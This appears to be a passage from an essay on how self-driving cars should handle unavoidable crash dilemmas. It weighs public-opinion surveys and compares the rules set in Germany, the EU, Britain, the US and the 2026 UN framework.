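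This makes opinion one kind of evidence about which setting is right, though not a very strong one. Some researchers give it much more weight. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments with simulated dilemmas, quotes the view that an ethical decision system "should be based on human decisions made in the same context". But a driver's choice in a simulator may reflect panic or prejudice, and programmers have time to do better. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white people. The averages might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would think this justified programming cars with the same bias.

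Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on a rule, their work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. A government that decides not to favour children, for instance, should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child, and should be ready to explain its decision. Awad and colleagues do not claim that the majority is right. Their advice is good, but it concerns how to introduce a rule, and a government could follow it whether the rule was good or bad.

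How much public opinion matters also depends on the ethical theory. A consequentialist counts people's fears and buying habits among the consequences of a setting. Bracanović's argument that a mandatory setting would spread dread depends on this kind of evidence, and the American participants' approval of harm minimisation gives it little support. For a deontologist, a passenger's right not to be killed is no weaker because 76 per cent of participants would override it to save ten pedestrians.

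Contractualists care about what people would agree to under fair conditions, which limits what they can learn from surveys. The British answers, for example, shifted with where participants imagined their relatives would be. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked about a single setting for all cars, they came a little closer to fair conditions by reminding participants that they might be either occupants or pedestrians. The British still chose to save the most lives and the Japanese to save pedestrians. A contractualist who wanted one worldwide setting would need reasons from beyond the survey to explain why one of these answers was mistaken.

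Public opinion matters more to the question of who may decide. The Americans who approved of sacrificing the passenger but opposed a law requiring it were consistent, just as people can admire kidney donors and still reject compulsory donation. A legislature has to answer to them, so their opposition is a reason for caution even if the setting is right. But their opposition doesn't settle the matter, because a car's setting also affects children and others who weren't surveyed.

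Awad and colleagues hope that their results will lead governments to organise public consultations. Unlike a website, a consultation could give people the arguments before asking for their answers. People who had heard why everyone can be in more danger when each driver protects themselves might still oppose a mandatory setting, but a legislature would then know their reasons as well as their answers.

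## What the law already requires or forbids

Germany, the first country to regulate crash dilemmas, consulted experts instead of polling the public. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, that included philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), commission member Christoph Luetge writes that few countries, if any, had drawn up such a broad ethics code before regulating.

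The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed on 20 rules. These matter most in a crash:

- Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Software may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
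- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not.

The members also wanted cars to drive so defensively that dilemmas would not arise. They doubted that anyone could program a choice between two lives in a way that was "ethically unquestionable".

### Where the Commission's rules conflict

The Commission knew that even the rule about property could go wrong. A car that hit a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill, and damage to a city's power grid could hurt many people. The Commission kept the rule because engineers could apply it with existing technology and it would work in most cases.

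It is hard to see how a car can reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another. The Commission's answer depends on when someone makes the choice. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. Those passengers are identifiable when the state decides to fire, but a programmer writing a general rule doesn't know whom it will kill. The Commission compared such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk of infection.

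The Commission recognised that this argument works only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. In the running example, turning right instead of going straight lowers the risk for people who are equally likely to be in any of the six places, but not for someone who is always the passenger. Real traffic falls between these two cases, since some people walk far more than they ride.

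The Commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It suggested a possible exception when several lives are already in immediate danger, but its members could not agree on it and called for more research. The exception is easiest to accept when a car can steer to hit fewer of the people already in its path. In the running case, however, each manoeuvre endangers different people.

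The Commission also held that nobody may oblige passengers to give up their lives for others. When the outcomes in the running case are certain, the Commission's principles therefore count against every manoeuvre. Turning right sacrifices the passenger, and turning left kills one person to save four. Going ahead kills four people who may have done nothing to create the risk. Hübner and White's two definitions differ on whether someone crossing a road counts as "non-involved".

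The Commission was closer to Millar than to Gogoll and Müller on who should decide. It imagined a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. The members thought that even if a programmer made the right choice, the person in the car would lose control over a decision about their own life, and the state might become very paternalistic. But they did not recommend personal settings, and their protection for uninvolved people would rule out the most selfish ones.

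### What Germany enacted

The Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. When the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not give one more weight than another because of personal characteristics.

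*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) translates this last clause as referring to harm. But the German word in the government's bill for the Act is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The clause therefore applies to a car's choice between a 0.4 and a 0.8 chance of death, as well as to a choice between certain deaths.

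Parliament left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it also did not require cars to protect as many people as possible. In its notes to the bill, the government explained that rules for individual dilemmas would always be incomplete, so general rules were more suitable. That is a good reason not to list cases, but it does not explain why the law has no rule about the number of people endangered, since "endanger fewer people" is as general as "ignore age".

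A 2022 government decree added more detail. According to the text on Verkehrslexikon, a German traffic-law website, a car must avoid hitting people outside it whenever it can do so by emergency braking or by a swerve that endangers nobody. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it may not give the occupants priority. Kirchmair reports that this became known as the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to Christoph von Hugo's promise to put Mercedes customers first.

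In the running case, braking cannot prevent the collision and both swerves endanger someone, so the duty to avoid hitting people doesn't settle what the car should do. But the Mercedes rule forbids the car to value its passenger's life more and turn left for that reason. The rule would cap the ethical knob's x, the weight on the passenger's life, at 0.5. A car with x at 0.6 would break the rule but still turn right in the risk version, so an inspector who saw only that turn would miss the violation.

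| Setting | What the car does in the risk version | Position under the German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Put the passenger first | Turns left | Forbidden |
| Spare the young | Depends on people's ages | Forbidden |
| Minimise expected deaths | Turns right | Not expressly forbidden, but many lawyers would object |
| Maximin | Goes ahead | Not expressly forbidden |
| Brake in lane | Goes ahead | Not expressly forbidden |

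The Act's crash provision does not mention settings chosen by users. A manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets the technical requirements, so it could hardly offer a selfish mode. An altruistic mode might be lawful, because the Mercedes rule does not stop a car from ranking its occupants below other people. However, the decree gives the highest priority to everyone's safety, including the occupants'.

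When the government drafted the bill, it assumed that private individuals would not own driverless cars for the foreseeable future. In May 2026, the cars could still operate only in approved areas, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. So for now, a taxi or bus company, rather than a passenger, would probably choose any personal setting. Under Millar's argument, the company would have no claim to choose, like the owner of a driverless delivery van.

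### Kirchmair's case for a rule about numbers

Kirchmair thinks the Act is a useful start but a poor model for other countries, because it does not specify whether a car should sacrifice a smaller group to protect a larger one. Manufacturers can decide this as long as they follow the Act's few prohibitions. He argues that private companies have no right to make such life-and-death decisions.

He also objects to borrowing the answer from criminal law. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could not stop and had people ahead, to the left and to the right, which is almost the running case. Kohler asked whether a court should punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". But a court judges one person after a crash, while a legislature writes a rule for thousands of future crashes. A driver's defence of necessity therefore doesn't show what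 the software should do.

Kirchmair bases his argument on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers. A state that forbade cars to minimise harm would let the larger group die, and a state that required them to do so would be responsible for deaths in the smaller group. He concludes that governments must justify either choice, and that leaving the decision to manufacturers does not remove that need.

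Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity strictly forbids offsetting some lives against others. Kirchmair replies that a car crash differs from shooting down a hijacked plane, which kills everyone on board for certain. The choice in a crash is usually between chances of harm, and people on the road share its dangers. He cites the European Court of Human Rights, which found that Russian forces did not violate the right to life by using gas to end a theatre siege in Moscow, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered. Swerving towards a pedestrian does not help that pedestrian, so the comparison gives only limited support to harm minimisation.

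He also argues, less convincingly, that the law already takes numbers into account because it punishes genocide differently from murder. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, and a killer can have many victims without that intention.

Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 arguably neither requires nor forbids harm minimisation, although the duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group. This supports having some rule more strongly than it supports harm minimisation in particular. It also leaves European countries room to choose different rules, especially since many of their constitutions lack Germany's explicit guarantee of dignity.

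He is right that programmers need more precise instructions than human drivers do. Suppose hard braking cut the risk of death for each of the four pedestrians in the running case to 0.05, while turning right still gave the passenger a 0.4 risk. A law requiring cars to protect the larger group would send the car right, but a law requiring them to minimise expected deaths would send it straight ahead, since that would cause 0.2 expected deaths instead of 0.4. Legislators who wanted to "save more lives" would have to choose one of these rules before programmers could implement it.

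### What the European Union has settled

The EU adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. The rules, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, require a car to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. As in Germany, the car may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or rank people outside it below those inside. Vehicles approved under these rules therefore cannot have passenger-first settings, whether a manufacturer or a user chooses them.

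The EU rules also leave open how many people a car may endanger to save others. Kirchmair points out that the answer depends on how regulators interpret the duty to minimise risks. In the running case, a harm minimiser and a follower of the maximin rule would program the car differently, and both could claim to comply with the EU rules.

The EU also tells manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. This clearly allows software to treat a pedestrian as easier to injure than someone in a car. It is less clear how the software should treat an elderly pedestrian, whose age adds to the risk of dying in a collision. The car has to use a personal characteristic to estimate that risk accurately, and it underestimates the danger if it ignores age. The Munich team's planner, which considers whether people are inside a vehicle but ignores their age, is a workable compromise.

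*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left these crash requirements unchanged. It began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, but only for automated valet parking. A car parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Regulators can demand this in a car park because a slow car can nearly always stop, but they could not realistically demand it on a country road.

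### A safety standard in Britain and a gap in the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard, not a rule for crash dilemmas. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer overall.

This standard limits how much harm the cars may do, but not who suffers it. Suppose there are two fleets of a million cars, and each fleet causes 40 deaths a year. In one, 30 of the dead are passengers and 10 are pedestrians, while in the other, 10 are passengers and 30 are pedestrians. If careful and competent drivers would have caused 50 deaths, both fleets are safer than those drivers, even though their cars may follow opposite settings. The standard also doesn't settle the running case, because careful drivers could disagree about whether to turn left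 or right.

Ministers could include a rule about unavoidable harm in their safety principles, but the Act does not require one. It also does not give users a right to choose an ethics setting. It generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and holds the company behind the system accountable instead. Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin propose nearly the opposite, which is to keep responsibility close to the user. If Britain allowed personal settings, it would have to decide whether someone who chose a dangerous one should still be protected from prosecution.

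Kirchmair found no federal or state rule for crash dilemmas in the United States in 2023. He gives the example of Arizona, where a driverless car must obey traffic laws and reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, such as by stopping somewhere safe when a sensor breaks. This requirement does not cover a working car that is about to hit someone whatever it does. Where no rule covers crash dilemmas, a manufacturer can choose a setting or let users choose one, but a court may still hold the manufacturer liable after a crash.

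### One rule per country or one for the world

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a global framework for automated driving, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). It includes a new UN Regulation, No. 185, which covers cars, vans, lorries and buses, according to the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN Regulations suit countries where officials approve vehicles before sale. The forum's experts also drafted a companion text that could be adopted by countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

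The companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to manage safety systematically, test their systems in simulation and on real roads, document the evidence and monitor cars after sale. The summary lists no rule on whom a car should endanger and no right for users to choose. In September 2026, a UN working party was still revising its guidance on interpreting the new framework. The older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which Hölzer cites, comes closer to a crash rule because it restricts when a car may swerve.

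| Jurisdiction | Rule for choosing between people | Settings chosen by users |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No weighting by personal features; people outside may not rank below occupants | Not mentioned in the crash provision, but selfish settings would break the rules |
| European Union | As in Germany, with attention to vulnerability | Not mentioned in the crash requirements, but selfish settings would break them |
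| United Kingdom | None in the 2024 Act, only an overall safety standard | No right to choose in the Act |
| United Nations, 2026 framework | None in the published summary | None in the published summary |
| United States | None at federal or state level in 2023 | No crash rule restricting them in 2023 |

The German parliament's research service reports that studies and companies cite the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the main obstacle to selling self-driving cars widely. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom calls for operating permits to be harmonised across the EU. It also complains that adding neighbouring streets to an approved area can in effect require a new approval.

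These complaints are about permits and technical standards, which countries could share without sharing a full crash rule. EU rules already require a self-driving car to follow the traffic laws of whichever country it is in. If Austria required harm minimisation and Germany banned it, the same car could change its setting at the border, much as it switches to the local speed limit. Manufacturers would have to pay for some extra testing, and passengers would need to know that the car's priorities had changed.

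Gogoll and Müller's argument also supports a common rule only for cars that might meet. A selfish car in Munich cannot take advantage of a harm-minimising car in Tokyo. Britain and Japan could therefore choose different settings without recreating the prisoner's dilemma, just as Britain and France can drive on different sides of the road. Each country would still need one rule for its own roads, and neighbouring countries with heavy cross-border traffic might need to share one.

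Equal treatment is a better reason for some worldwide rules. If it is wrong to program a car to hit someone because of their gender, it is wrong in every country, however people there answer surveys. The UN could model rules on the EU's bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting passengers first, because countries could accept both bans while still disagreeing about whether to kill one person to save four. Agreement on that question would be much harder to reach, since even the 14 members of the German commission could not agree.
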